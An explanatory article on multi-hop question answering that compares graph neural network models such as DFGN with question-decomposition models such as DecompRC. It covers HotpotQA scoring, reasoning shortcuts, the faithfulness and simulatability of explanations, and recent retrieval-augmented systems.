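# Graph-Based and Decomposition-Based Question Answering: Does an Explicit Reasoning Route Make a Model More Interpretable?

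## What is being compared, and what would count as interpretable?

Multi-hop question answering is the task of answering questions that require combining two or more facts, each of which counts as one *hop*. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, call the ordered sequence of hops a *reasoning chain*, in which each intermediate conclusion is a necessary premise for the next. Researchers use multi-hop questions to test whether a computer system can reason over text and, increasingly, whether it can show how it reached its answer.

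The answer to "Kristine Moore Gebbie is a professor at a university founded in what year?" is 1966, because Gebbie joined the nursing faculty of Flinders University, which was founded that year. The question doesn't name Flinders, but answering it requires identifying the university first. An unnamed entity that links two facts like this is a *bridge entity*, and a question that depends on one is a bridge question.

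### HotpotQA and its scores

The Gebbie question comes from HotpotQA, a set of 112,779 questions that Yang, Qi and colleagues introduced in *HotpotQA* (2018). Crowd workers read the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles and wrote a question that needed both to answer. For bridge questions, a hyperlink led from one article to the other. For comparison questions, the two articles came from a list of similar things, and the worker asked, for instance, whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC are from the same country. A comparison question also takes two facts, but it names both entities, so there is no bridge to find.

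The workers also marked the sentences that establish the answer, which Yang and colleagues call *supporting facts*. For the Gebbie question, these would be one that places her at Flinders and one that gives the university's founding year. In the dataset's "distractor" setting, a system receives the two paragraphs that the question writer saw and eight *distractor paragraphs*, which an automatic search picked from Wikipedia for their word overlap with the question. In the harder "full wiki" setting, the system has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them.

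Two scores grade the answers. *Exact match* is the share of answers identical to the reference. *F1* is the average word overlap with the reference, computed from precision (how much of the system's answer is in the reference) and recall (how much of the reference is in the system's answer). A system that answers "July 1966" where the reference has "1966" gets no exact match, but its precision is 1/2 and its recall 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The same two scores apply to the supporting facts that a system picks out, and Yang and colleagues add a joint score that multiplies the two precisions and the two recalls:

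P(joint) = P(answer) × P(facts), R(joint) = R(answer) × R(facts), joint F1 = 2 × P(joint) × R(joint) / (P(joint) + R(joint))

If the system that answered "July 1966" also picked both supporting facts plus one irrelevant sentence, its joint precision would be 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, its joint recall 1, and its joint F1 0.5. Papers usually report all these scores on a scale of 0 to 100. The first baseline model reached an answer F1 of 58.99 in the distractor setting and 34.40 in the full wiki setting, while crowd workers scored 91.40 on a sample of 1,000 questions.

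### Two families and a claimed trade-off

A *graph-based model* represents entities or sentences as nodes and answers by passing learned messages, which are lists of numbers, along the edges between them. In DFGN (*Dynamically Fused Graph Network for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Xiao et al., 2019), an edge joins two entities that occur in the same sentence, so a sentence that mentions both Gebbie and Flinders University would connect their nodes. Over several rounds, the model updates the numbers at each node using information from its neighbours. It then selects a stretch of text, such as "1966", as its answer, and can also select supporting sentences. The intermediate steps are arithmetic on long lists of numbers.

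A *decomposition-based model* splits the question into sub-questions, answers them and combines the answers. DecompRC, described in *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (Min, Zhong and colleagues, 2019), cuts the sub-questions out of the original wording and passes each to a reading model that can handle only one hop. *Ask to Understand* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2022) applies the same procedure to the Gebbie question. The first sub-question asks at which university Gebbie is a professor. The answer, Flinders University, is inserted into the second, which asks what year Flinders University was founded. The user sees an *explicit reasoning route*, a readable sequence of intermediate steps shown with the answer.

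Versions of both approaches appear in systems that run on large language models. The system in *Only Ask What You Don't Know* (2026) still plans its document searches as lists of sub-questions. *GRASP* (2026) includes a transcript in which a language model answers a question much like the Gebbie question, about the university where Sergei Tokarev was a professor. The model looks up Moscow State University, finds the date 25 January 1755, and writes out both steps before concluding "1755". *KGCaRe* (2026) describes a graph-based system in which language models help to build a *knowledge graph*, a store of facts in the form entity, relation, entity. Its evaluation uses 500 HotpotQA questions, and its full title describes the method as "explainable".

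Li and colleagues make the usual comparison: graph networks capture relations between scattered pieces of evidence and so perform well, but the process is a "black box" because nobody knows which nodes took part in the reasoning for the final answer. They write that decomposition follows a route a person might follow and exposes its intermediate evidence, but its performance is "usually much worse". They attribute this to *error accumulation*, the loss of accuracy when later steps build on wrong earlier ones. For example, Gebbie held a chair at Columbia University before she moved to Adelaide. If the first step wrongly returns Columbia, the final answer will be wrong even if the second step finds Columbia's founding year correctly.

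Even the people who built these systems did not agree on either half of this claim. Xiao and colleagues conclude that DFGN produces "reliable and explainable reasoning chains", which is hard to reconcile with calling it a black box. In the results table of *Ask to Understand*, DFGN and DecompRC are nearly tied on accuracy, with F1 scores of 69.34 and 69.63 and exact match scores of 55.66 and 55.20. Results in the full wiki setting fit the claim better. On the public leaderboard of March 2019, the graph-based model Cognitive Graph scored 48.87 F1, compared with 40.65 for DecompRC. But systems in that setting also have to find their own paragraphs, so the gap may come as much from search as from reasoning. *Ask to Understand* also cites later graph models that its table leaves out, so these few scores are not enough to determine which family is more accurate.

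### Right answers without the hops

A model can often answer a multi-hop question without making the hops, although the comparison also assumes that it has made them. It can instead use a *shortcut*, a pattern that gives the right answer without the intended reasoning. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) gives the example of a question about the title that the IFFHS, a football statistics federation, awarded in 1992 to the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel. The intended route runs through the father, Peter Schmeichel. But only one passage in the ten paragraphs provided mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992, so a model can match those words and return "World's Best Goalkeeper" without identifying the father. Jiang and Bansal found such shortcuts in 26 of 50 sampled bridge questions. When they added decoy documents that offered a second match for the shortcut but left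 the true answer valid, the exact match score of a strong standard model fell from 42.32 to 26.67.

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that cannot make two hops because it reads each paragraph separately. It uses the pretrained language model BERT and keeps the answer from the paragraph that scores best. It reached 67.08 F1 in the distractor setting, when the best score on the leaderboard was just under 70. People can also answer many of the questions without making both hops. Graduate students scored 87.37 F1 on bridge questions with all ten paragraphs, and 82.06 after the researchers removed one of the two paragraphs that were supposed to be necessary.

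When the same group sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, only 27 needed more than one hop. Another 35 were easy because the distractors were weak; typically, only one paragraph described the right type of thing. In 26, part of the question was enough to find the answer, 8 were ordinary one-hop questions, and the remaining 4 had faulty reference answers. By contrast, the one-paragraph model did little better than chance on comparison questions that clearly required both facts.

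One of the 27 real multi-hop questions closely resembles the Gebbie question. It asks for the city of the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor, and it takes two hops because the distractors describe several universities. The number of hops therefore depends on the paragraphs as well as the question. If only one of the ten paragraphs given with the Gebbie question describes a university, a model that looks for a founding year will answer 1966 whether or not it has connected anything to Gebbie. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model followed the intended route, even when the model prints that route beside the answer.

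### Three meanings of "interpretable"

When researchers call a system interpretable, they may mean that a person can read its steps, that the steps produced the answer, or that a person can use the steps to predict what the system will do. A system can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others.

Decomposition has an obvious advantage in readability, since sub-questions are sentences and messages between graph nodes are not. Readability is related to *plausibility*, or how convincing an explanation is to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that led to the model's prediction. A complete printout of every number in a graph network would be perfectly faithful but useless to a reader. It is harder to notice when an explanation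 is convincing but unfaithful.

Suppose a system answers the Gebbie question with 1966 and prints two steps: Gebbie is a professor at Flinders University, and Flinders University was founded in 1966. Both steps are true and they fit together, so a reader who checks them against Wikipedia will find nothing wrong. Now suppose the system had learned in training to return the year closest to the word "founded", and a separate component wrote the steps afterwards to suit the answer. The explanation would then be plausible but unfaithful. If the question named a professor at another university and the paragraphs stayed the same, the system would still answer 1966 and print two new steps to support it.

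Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness because people cannot tell by looking whether an explanation matches the model's computation. If they understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude human-made reference labels, which record how people think the model ought to reason. This rules out HotpotQA's supporting-fact score as a test of faithfulness, because it measures agreement with the sentences that crowd workers marked, although Yang and colleagues present it as a test of explainability. In their baseline, one part of the network picks the supporting facts and another picks the answer, on top of shared layers. When they dropped the training on supporting facts, answer F1 fell only from 58.28 to 56.19. A model can evidently answer about as well without learning to name its evidence, so naming the right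 sentences does not establish that it relied on them.

Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires interfering with the model. One method that Jacovi and Goldberg describe is erasure, which means deleting the part of the input that the explanation marks as important and seeing whether the answer changes. They hold models with supposedly built-in explanations to the same standard, and say that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking before anyone relies on it. Their example is attention, the weights that a network places on different words, which researchers treated as a ready-made explanation until later experiments cast doubt on it. Sub-questions are open to the same doubt. DecompRC, for instance, tries several decompositions of each question and uses a learned scorer to choose among the resulting answers, but the sub-questions it shows do not explain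 the scorer's choice.

Researchers call this kind of predictability *simulatability*. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as the degree to which someone who has a model's explanations can correctly predict its outputs, and distinguishes it from faithfulness. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. This is too easy when the route ends in "1966", because the route already gives the answer. Counterfactual simulation is harder because the person sees the question, the route and the answer, then must predict what the model will do when the input changes, such as when someone adds a paragraph about a second university.

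People's impressions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helps them predict a model's output. Hase and Bansal, in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), tested five explanation methods on text and tabular data and found clear gains in prediction for only two, each under limited conditions. Users' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict whether it helped. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn from the highlights when to trust the answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

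Someone who checks a model before others rely on it needs to know which of these properties the route has. Mavi and colleagues name finance, law and healthcare as fields where adoption depends on interpretability, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that played no part in the prediction. Faithfulness also matters to an engineer debugging a system that gave the wrong year. With a faithful route, the engineer can see whether the system picked the wrong university or misread the date, and can repair that step. An unfaithful route may lead the engineer to a step that had no influence on the answer. When the answer is right, as with 1966, an unfaithful route may lead a checker to approve a system that will fail when its documents describe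 two universities.

Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness judged by degree, for particular models and tasks or even particular inputs. An explanation simplifies the computation and must lose something, so they do not expect any explanation to be faithful everywhere. By that standard, a checker could reasonably trust a system's routes on comparison questions but not on bridge questions.

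## How does a graph neural network answer a multi-hop question?

A graph neural network answers a question by repeatedly updating the list of numbers, or *vector*, at each node. DFGN is a useful example because Li and colleagues chose it to represent graph models in their comparison and then built their own system on it. DFGN works in HotpotQA's distractor setting, so it starts with a question and ten paragraphs.

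### Turning paragraphs into a graph

DFGN first drops paragraphs that have little to do with the question. A BERT-based classifier scores each paragraph against the question from 0 to 1, and DFGN keeps those that score above 0.1. The threshold is low because later stages cannot recover a dropped paragraph. *Dynamically Fused Graph Network for Multi-hop Reasoning* reports 97% recall and 69% precision on supporting facts at this stage.

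A standard language-processing tool then finds named entities in the remaining text, and up to 40 of them become nodes. DFGN draws an edge between two entities in any of three cases:

- they occur in the same sentence;
- they have the same wording, even if they are in different paragraphs;
- one is the central entity of a paragraph, taken from its title sentence, and the other occurs elsewhere in that paragraph.

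Suppose one paragraph places Gebbie at Flinders University, and another gives the university's founding year, 1966, and its location, Adelaide, in separate sentences. The same-sentence rule links Gebbie to Flinders, Flinders to 1966 and Flinders to Adelaide. The same-wording rule links the mentions of Flinders across the two paragraphs. These edges have no labels, so the edge to 1966 and the edge to Adelaide both record only that two names occurred in the same sentence.

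The graph is also limited by what the entity finder recognises. In 31.3% of the development questions, at least one supporting sentence contained no entity that the finder recognised, so no path through the graph could reach that sentence. In one such failure, the finder missed the name "Farrukhzad Khosrau V", which was the model's only possible starting point.

### Passing messages

BERT takes the question and the remaining paragraphs together as input and produces a starting vector of 768 numbers for each word or piece of a word. Another layer compares the question with the text. DFGN then makes a vector for each entity by taking the average and the maximum, at each position, of the vectors for the words that name it.

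Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, wrote down the general form of the next step, for graphs whose nodes were atoms:

m(v) = Σ M(h(v), h(w), e(v,w)), summed over every neighbour w of v

h′(v) = U(h(v), m(v))

Here h(v) is the current vector at node v, h(w) is the vector at a neighbour, and e(v,w) describes the edge between them. The function M computes one message per neighbour, and m(v) is the sum of these messages. The function U combines this sum with the old vector to give the new one, h′(v). In each round, all nodes update at once. After the last round, a *readout* function R turns the final vectors into an output. Training adjusts M, U and R.

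In a simple example, each node holds one number, and the edges are Gebbie–Flinders, Flinders–1966 and Flinders–Adelaide. Gebbie starts at 1 because the question names her, and the other nodes start at 0. Each node sends every neighbour a message equal to half its own value, then adds the messages it receives to its own value.

| | Gebbie | Flinders | 1966 | Adelaide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
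| After round 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 2 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In round 1, only Flinders has a neighbour with a value above 0. In round 2, 1966 and Adelaide each receive half of Flinders's 0.5, which is 0.25. Gebbie also gets 0.25 back, because messages travel both ways along an edge.

Gebbie's value takes two rounds to reach 1966 because the two nodes are two edges apart. But 1966 and Adelaide have the same value, and would even after a hundred rounds, because they occupy identical positions in the graph. Reachability alone doesn't distinguish "founded in" from "located in".

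Suppose that messages from Flinders to 1966 had a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5, and those to Adelaide had a weight of 0.1. The two nodes would then finish at 0.45 and 0.05, which gives the right answer. But the same fixed weights would also give 1966 if the question were about the university's city, so the calculation has to depend on the question. In a real model, the vectors and weights are learned. BERT processes the question together with the words around "1966" and "Adelaide", so the two nodes hold different vectors before the first message, and the weights can depend on that difference.

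### Weighting the messages

Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, introduced the most common way to calculate such weights. For a node i and a neighbour j:

s(i,j) = LeakyReLU(a · [W h(i) ‖ W h(j)])

α(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / Σ exp(s(i,k)), summed over every neighbour k of i

h′(i) = σ(Σ α(i,j) W h(j)), summed over every neighbour j of i

W is a learned matrix that transforms every node's vector in the same way. ‖ joins two vectors end to end, and the dot product with a learned vector a turns the result into a single number. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones to a fifth of their size. The score s(i,j) therefore depends on what both nodes contain. The second line uses the exponential function, exp, to turn the scores into positive weights α that add up to 1. The third line adds up the neighbours' transformed vectors, each multiplied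 by its weight, and applies σ, a simple non-linear function. A node counts as its own neighbour, so it can keep some of its old content. If Flinders has a score of 2 for Gebbie and 0 for 1966, Adelaide and itself, Gebbie's weight is 0.71 and the others get 0.10 each.

Shao, Cui and colleagues point out in *Is Graph Structure Necessary for Multi-hop Question Answering?* (2020) that graph attention is a special case of self-attention, the mechanism inside BERT, with the weights restricted to edges that the designers allow.

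DFGN makes each sending node divide a total weight of 1 among its recipients, whereas in the standard version each receiving node divides that total among its sources. This matters for the tie between 1966 and Adelaide because both candidate answers now receive shares of the same total from Flinders. Flinders might send 0.6 of its information to 1966, 0.3 back to Gebbie and 0.1 to Adelaide.

Before each round, DFGN also calculates a *soft mask*, a number between 0 and 1 for every entity:

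mask(i) = sigmoid(q · V e(i) / √d)

The vector q is the average of the question's word vectors, e(i) is the entity's vector, V is a learned matrix, and d is the vector length, which the designers set to 300. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. DFGN multiplies each entity's vector by its mask, so an entity with a mask near 0 passes on almost nothing. After the round, DFGN updates the question's vectors with the new entity vectors, so different nodes can have high masks in the next round. Ideally, for the Gebbie question, Gebbie would have a high mask first, then Flinders.

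Xiao and colleagues give an example of this. The first mask picked out "Barrack" and "British Army Lynx", and the second picked out mentions of "IRA", which connected the two paragraphs and was also the answer. But they trained the masks to do something like this. Wherever a program could detect a starting entity in the question, they ran a breadth-first search outwards from that entity, one edge at a time, and training penalised masks that differed from the result. A mask that moves from Gebbie to her neighbours is therefore partly imitating a search procedure, which makes it weaker evidence that the model worked out the chain for itself.

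### Returning to the text

The answer to a HotpotQA question doesn't have to be an entity, so DFGN can't just choose the best node. Instead, it attaches each entity's updated vector to the words that name the entity, then runs an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence in order, over the whole text. The LSTM spreads the information the entities have received to the words around them, so DFGN could still answer "1966" if the entity finder had missed the date.

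The steps from entity vectors to updated text make up one *fusion block*, and the main version of DFGN has two. Four more LSTMs then predict the supporting sentences, the first word of the answer, the last word, and the type of answer, in that order. The last three receive the output of the supporting-sentence LSTM as well as the text. The predicted supporting sentences therefore influence the choice of answer, but the answer can still come from other sentences.

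A model can bring two facts together and still fail to use them. DFGN got one comparison question wrong even though it only had to tell whether February 20, 1959 or February 10, 1967 came first. Xiao and colleagues attribute the error to its lack of numerical ability.

Later models used richer graphs. The Hierarchical Graph Network has nodes for the question, paragraphs, sentences and entities, connected by seven types of edge. It runs only one round of graph attention, even though HotpotQA's questions are supposed to take two hops. One round can be enough partly because its text encoder, RoBERTa, processes the question and paragraphs together and can combine facts before the graph stage starts. The number of rounds is therefore a poor guide to the number of reasoning steps. *Graph Attention with Hierarchies for Multi-hop Question Answering* (He, Gorinski and colleagues, 2023) modified this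 network to update one level at a time, such as paragraphs before sentences, so that nodes at one level can gather information before passing it to the next.

### Graphs with named relations

Unlike DFGN's edges, the edges in a knowledge graph are labeled. The graph would store "Flinders University, founded in, 1966" and "Flinders University, located in, Adelaide" as different kinds of fact. According to *Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Lan, He and colleagues, 2021), systems that reason over such a graph usually extract the part near the entities in the question, pass information through it and rank the entities they reach.

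QA-GNN, which Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues introduced in *QA-GNN* (2021), answers multiple-choice questions, many of them about common sense. For each answer option, it collects the concepts on short paths between those in the question and those in the option. A language model scores how relevant each concept is, and the 200 best stay in the graph. QA-GNN then adds a node for the question and option together, and links it to the concepts they mention. The message from a node s to a node t is:

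m(s,t) = f(h(s), u(s), r(s,t))

Here f is a learned function, h(s) is the sender's vector, u(s) encodes the sender's node type (for example, whether the question mentions it), and r(s,t) encodes the relation on the edge and the types of both nodes. In the Gebbie graph, the messages from Flinders to 1966 and Adelaide would differ, even though both are computed from the same Flinders vector. The attention weights also depend on the relation and the relevance scores.

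After five rounds, QA-GNN scores the option from three vectors: the language model's encoding of the text, the final state of the question node, and a summary of the graph. The first doesn't use the graph. On a test set from CommonsenseQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions, the language model RoBERTa scored 68.7% without a graph and 73.4% with QA-GNN. However, the graph module may be doing something simpler than multi-hop reasoning, since *GNN is a Counter?* (2021) describes a very simple counting module that outperformed existing graph modules.

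MHGRN, from Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*, scored 71.1% on the same test. It sends messages along whole paths instead of single edges. Leaving out some scaling terms, the message along a two-step path from j to i is:

α(path) × W(r₂) W(r₁) x(j)

The starting node has the vector x(j), and each relation has its own learned matrix W. For the path from Gebbie to 1966, the model would multiply Gebbie's vector by the matrix for "works at" and then by the matrix for "founded in". For the path to Adelaide, the second matrix would be for "located in". The weight α(path) depends on how well each relation suits the question, how sensibly one relation follows another, and which types of node are at the two ends. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, but MHGRN can compute the sum without listing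 them all. Accuracy began to fall when paths could be longer than three hops, which Feng and colleagues attribute to noise in the longer paths.

MHGRN assigns each path a weight, so it can also output the path with the highest weight. Feng and colleagues give the example of a path from "child" to "classroom" by the relation "at location", then to "schoolroom" by "synonym".

### What an engineer can inspect

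Calling these models "black boxes" is slightly misleading, because an engineer can print every number in them. The edges show where messages could travel, the masks show which entities DFGN favoured in each round, and the attention weights show how it divided information between neighbours. Veličković and colleagues suggested that analysing such weights might help interpretability.

Xiao and colleagues score a path by multiplying the masks and weights along it. Suppose the masks are 0.9 for Gebbie in round 1 and 0.8 for Flinders in round 2. The weight from Gebbie to Flinders is 1, and the weights from Flinders are 0.6 to 1966 and 0.1 to Adelaide. The path to 1966 then scores 0.9 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.43, and the path to Adelaide scores 0.07. A reader could take the path to 1966 as the model's reasoning chain.

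The results were much less clear on real questions. The average graph had 174.7 two-step paths. The highest-scoring path touched every supporting sentence in only 7.4% of questions, and the top ten together did so in 41.0%. These figures exclude the 31.3% of questions with an unreachable sentence, and they count a path as touching a sentence if it visits at least one entity in it. The results only weakly support the claim that DFGN produces reliable reasoning chains, at least if a chain means the single highest-scoring path.

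Yasunaga and colleagues traced the strongest weights in QA-GNN in a similar way. In one example, "elevator" and "basement" both led to "building", which led to the answer, "office building". They also tested a question with and without the word "not". When the question said a round brush was "not used for hair", the question node gave "hair" little weight and the model answered "art supply". Without "not", the weight on "hair" rose and the answer became "hair brush". This is better evidence than a trace alone because the weights and the answer changed together, but it doesn't establish that one caused the other.

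The weights don't directly show which relation a model used, the order of its steps, or how a message affected the answer. If DFGN assigns a weight of 0.6 from Flinders to 1966, the vector scaled by that weight might encode "founded in", or only that a year appears near the university's name. The order is unclear because all nodes update at once and BERT may have connected Gebbie to 1966 before the first message. A large weight means that a large share of a vector was passed on, but later layers may have used it as evidence against an answer. MHGRN does name the relations and their order, but its strongest path is one of many that contribute to the score, and the text vector contributes separately. Researchers have to remove edges and run the model again to find out which ones an answer depends on.

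### Graph methods in 2025 and 2026

Language models now do most question answering, and graphs usually help find evidence for them. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a system fetches relevant material and adds it to the language model's input. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys how graphs support this and other tasks, including memory and the coordination of several AI agents.

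Some of the best-known systems don't use a graph neural network for retrieval. HippoRAG uses Personalized PageRank, a fixed procedure similar to the toy calculation, to spread scores outwards from the entities in a question. It then fetches the documents connected to the highest-scoring entities. GraphRAG, whose name now also refers to the whole family, groups related entities into communities and has a language model write a report on each. However, Liu and colleagues note that one analysis found no significant difference in comprehensiveness or diversity between answers from these reports and answers from summaries written without a graph.

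Learned message passing is now used mainly in retrievers. *GNN-RAG* (2024) uses a graph neural network to retrieve multi-hop evidence from a knowledge graph, and a language model then answers from that evidence. GFM-RAG, described in *Graph Foundation Models* (2025), builds a knowledge graph from a set of documents and searches it with a graph network pretrained at large scale. *Retrieving Minimal and Sufficient Reasoning Subgraphs with Graph Foundation Models* (2026) uses a pretrained graph network to select a small subgraph that still contains enough information to answer the question.

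*UniGFM-RAG* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses message equations of the same form as those from 2017. It adds the question vector to the nodes most similar to the question, much as Gebbie started at 1. Each message depends on the relation as well as the nodes. After several rounds, the system passes the highest-scoring documents to a language model, which writes the answer. It also converts each document's node vector into a "graph prefix", a set of numbers that the language model receives with the document's text. This lets errors in the final answer train the retriever directly. Zhao and colleagues report better results than strong alternatives on three multi-hop datasets.

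*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) distinguishes systems that feed a graph network's output to a language model in this way from systems that give the model paths from a knowledge graph to guide and justify its reasoning. A person can read those paths, as well as the documents that UniGFM-RAG retrieves. But UniGFM-RAG also gives the language model prefixes, which a person cannot read because they are lists of unlabelled numbers.

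## How does question decomposition work?

A decomposition-based model passes words from one step to the next, unlike a graph network, which passes numbers between nodes. DecompRC, which Li and colleagues chose to represent decomposition-based models, does this with a very simple design.

### Cutting a question in two

To split a bridge question, DecompRC has to find the phrase that describes the bridge entity. It marks three points: the start of the phrase, its main noun and its end. A learned matrix turns BERT's word vectors into probabilities:

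Y = softmax(UW)

U holds the word vectors, W is the learned matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Y(i,j) is the probability that word i is the jth point. DecompRC picks the three positions, in order, that maximize Y(i₁,1) × Y(i₂,2) × Y(i₃,3). Min and colleagues needed only 200 hand-marked bridge questions to train this step, since finding a phrase is much easier than writing a question word by word.

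In the Gebbie question, the phrase runs from "Kristine" to "university", and "university" is its main noun. The remaining steps are:

1. Copy the phrase and replace the article before the main noun with "which". This gives "Kristine Moore Gebbie is a professor at which university".
2. Pass this to a reading model, which returns "Flinders University".
3. Put that answer where the phrase stood in the original question. This gives "Flinders University founded in what year?"
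4. Pass this to the same reading model, which returns "1966".

The reading model processes each paragraph separately, like the one-paragraph BERT model that did well on HotpotQA, but it was trained only on one-hop questions. The name "Flinders University" is therefore the only link between Gebbie's paragraph and the university's paragraph in these four steps.

However, questions aren't labelled as needing these steps, so DecompRC tries several types of reasoning in parallel. One is *intersection*, for questions about something that meets two conditions, such as an actor from *The Office* who also starred in *Stories USA*. Another leaves the question whole. For each type, a learned scorer takes the original question, the type of reasoning, the resulting answer and the paragraph it came from, and estimates whether the answer is right. DecompRC then returns the answer with the highest score.

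When Min and colleagues replaced this scorer with a model that chose the type of reasoning from the question alone, F1 on the development set fell by about seven points, from 70.57 to 63.59. A perfect choice every time would have given 76.75.

### Comparison questions

In a comparison question, neither sub-question has to wait for the other. DecompRC marks four points, the start and end of each name, and then uses rules to choose one of ten operations. The word "earlier", for example, leads to an operation that looks for the smaller number. "Who was born earlier, Emma Bull or Virginia Woolf?" becomes:

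1. "Emma Bull was born when?"
2. "Virginia Woolf was born when?"
3. Return the name with the smaller date.

For the question of whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC are from the same country, the last step would test whether two country names are equal. These operations are ordinary program code, so anyone who has the two sub-answers can work out exactly what the last step will return, which isn't true of any step that uses BERT.

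### Relations and meaning graphs

A sub-question can be a subject and a relation rather than a full sentence. *Decomposing Complex Questions Makes Multi-Hop QA Easier and More Interpretable* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents a three-stage system called RERC, short for Relation Extractor-Reader and Comparator. The Relation Extractor identifies the type of question, its subject and the relations to follow. For a question about the birthplace of Kévin Ledanois's father, it extracts the subject "Kévin Ledanois" and the relations "father" and "place of birth". The Reader, a separate language model, takes "Kévin Ledanois; father" and returns "Yvon Ledanois". It then takes "Yvon Ledanois; place of birth" and returns "Montreuil-sous-Bois". For bridge questions, the Reader's last answer is the final answer.

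For comparison questions, the Comparator reads the original question and the two sub-answers. It chooses one of four results: equal, not equal, first option or last option. The Comparator is a trained network, so people can't check it by reading a rule, as they can with DecompRC's comparison step.

Fu and colleagues made two versions of the extractor, one that chooses from 35 relation labels and one that copies words from the question. The first chose the right relations 99.9% of the time, but Fu and colleagues point out that their dataset contains few kinds of relation. A fixed list of 35 would be much less useful for questions that people write freely.

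*Interpretable AMR-Based Question Decomposition for Multi-hop Question Answering* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) splits the meaning of the question instead of its wording. The system converts the question into an Abstract Meaning Representation, a graph of the concepts in a sentence and the relations between them. For example, one question asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. Its graph contains two unknowns, the position and the woman. The system cuts the graph at "woman", and a language model turns each piece into a sub-question. The first asks who the woman was (Shirley Temple), and the second asks which government position Shirley Temple held (Chief of Protocol). This method is still decomposition because it uses the graph only to divide the question, and the reading model answers the sub-questions.

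### Three procedures for language models

A large language model can both write the sub-questions and answer them. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of getting a model to reason in writing. One test question was "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?"

A *chain of thought* is free-form step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. Here the model might write that The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004, so the answer is yes.

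In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, the model writes its reasoning as sub-questions and answers. It writes a sub-question about when The Shins formed and answers 1996, writes another about when Paramore formed and answers 2004, and then writes a marker that it has finished. Because it does all this in one pass, the original question and all the earlier text are still in its context (the text it can draw on) when it writes "2004".

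In *factored decomposition*, the model answers each sub-question in a separate context that does not contain the original question. The procedure is:

1. Give the model the original question and ask for a list of sub-questions. A sub-question may refer to the answer to another one.
2. Take each sub-question that contains no such reference, put it in a new context by itself, and collect the answer.
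3. Show these answers to the model that is keeping the list. It copies, deletes or edits the remaining sub-questions, and replaces references with answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model signals that it has enough information.
5. Give the model the original question with all the sub-questions and answers, and ask for the final answer.

The question about the bands needs only one round, because neither date depends on the other. The Gebbie question would need two. The model would start by writing two subquestions, one asking where Gebbie is a professor and the other asking when "the university from question 1" was founded. It could answer only the first right away. It would then edit the second to ask when Flinders University was founded, and answer it in another new context.

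Suppose a user adds, "I think the answer is no." In a chain of thought, that remark is in the context while the model recalls the dates, and could lead the model to write a false date. In factored decomposition, the call that finds Paramore's date contains only the question about Paramore, plus general instructions and examples. The remark could still affect which sub-questions the model writes and how it interprets the two dates at the end, because both steps include the original question.

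The same language model performs every step, and in these experiments it answered from memory, so the written steps don't show where "1996" came from. DecompRC at least identifies the paragraph behind each sub-answer.

### Decomposition in recent search systems

Current systems mostly use sub-questions to search for documents. Searching with the Gebbie question might find a page about her, but it could easily miss the page about Flinders, because that name isn't in the question. A sub-question that includes the name is a much better search query.

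Some systems plan all the sub-questions before searching. *D²Plan* (2026) has a language model write two to five numbered sub-questions, with placeholders for answers it doesn't have yet. *TaSR-RAG* (2026) uses incomplete facts instead of sentences. In that format, the Gebbie question would become "Gebbie, professor at, X" and "X, founded in, Y".

*Reasoning in Trees* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) arranges the sub-questions as a tree. Its system, RT-RAG, first lists what the question asks for, which entities it names and which ones are missing. It then produces five candidate trees and keeps the most common type, judged by depth and number of sub-questions. This makes RT-RAG less likely to choose an unusual plan, but two trees of the same type can contain quite different sub-questions. RT-RAG answers the sub-questions from the bottom of the tree upwards. At each step it generates several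 answers and keeps the most frequent one.

Other systems write one sub-question at a time, using each answer to choose the next. *MultiCube-RAG for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2026) instructs the model to ask only one-hop questions and to avoid questions such as one about the capital of the state where someone was born, which contains two hops. *D²F-ReAG* (2026) combines the two approaches by starting with a list and rewriting related sub-questions after each answer that it judges reliable.

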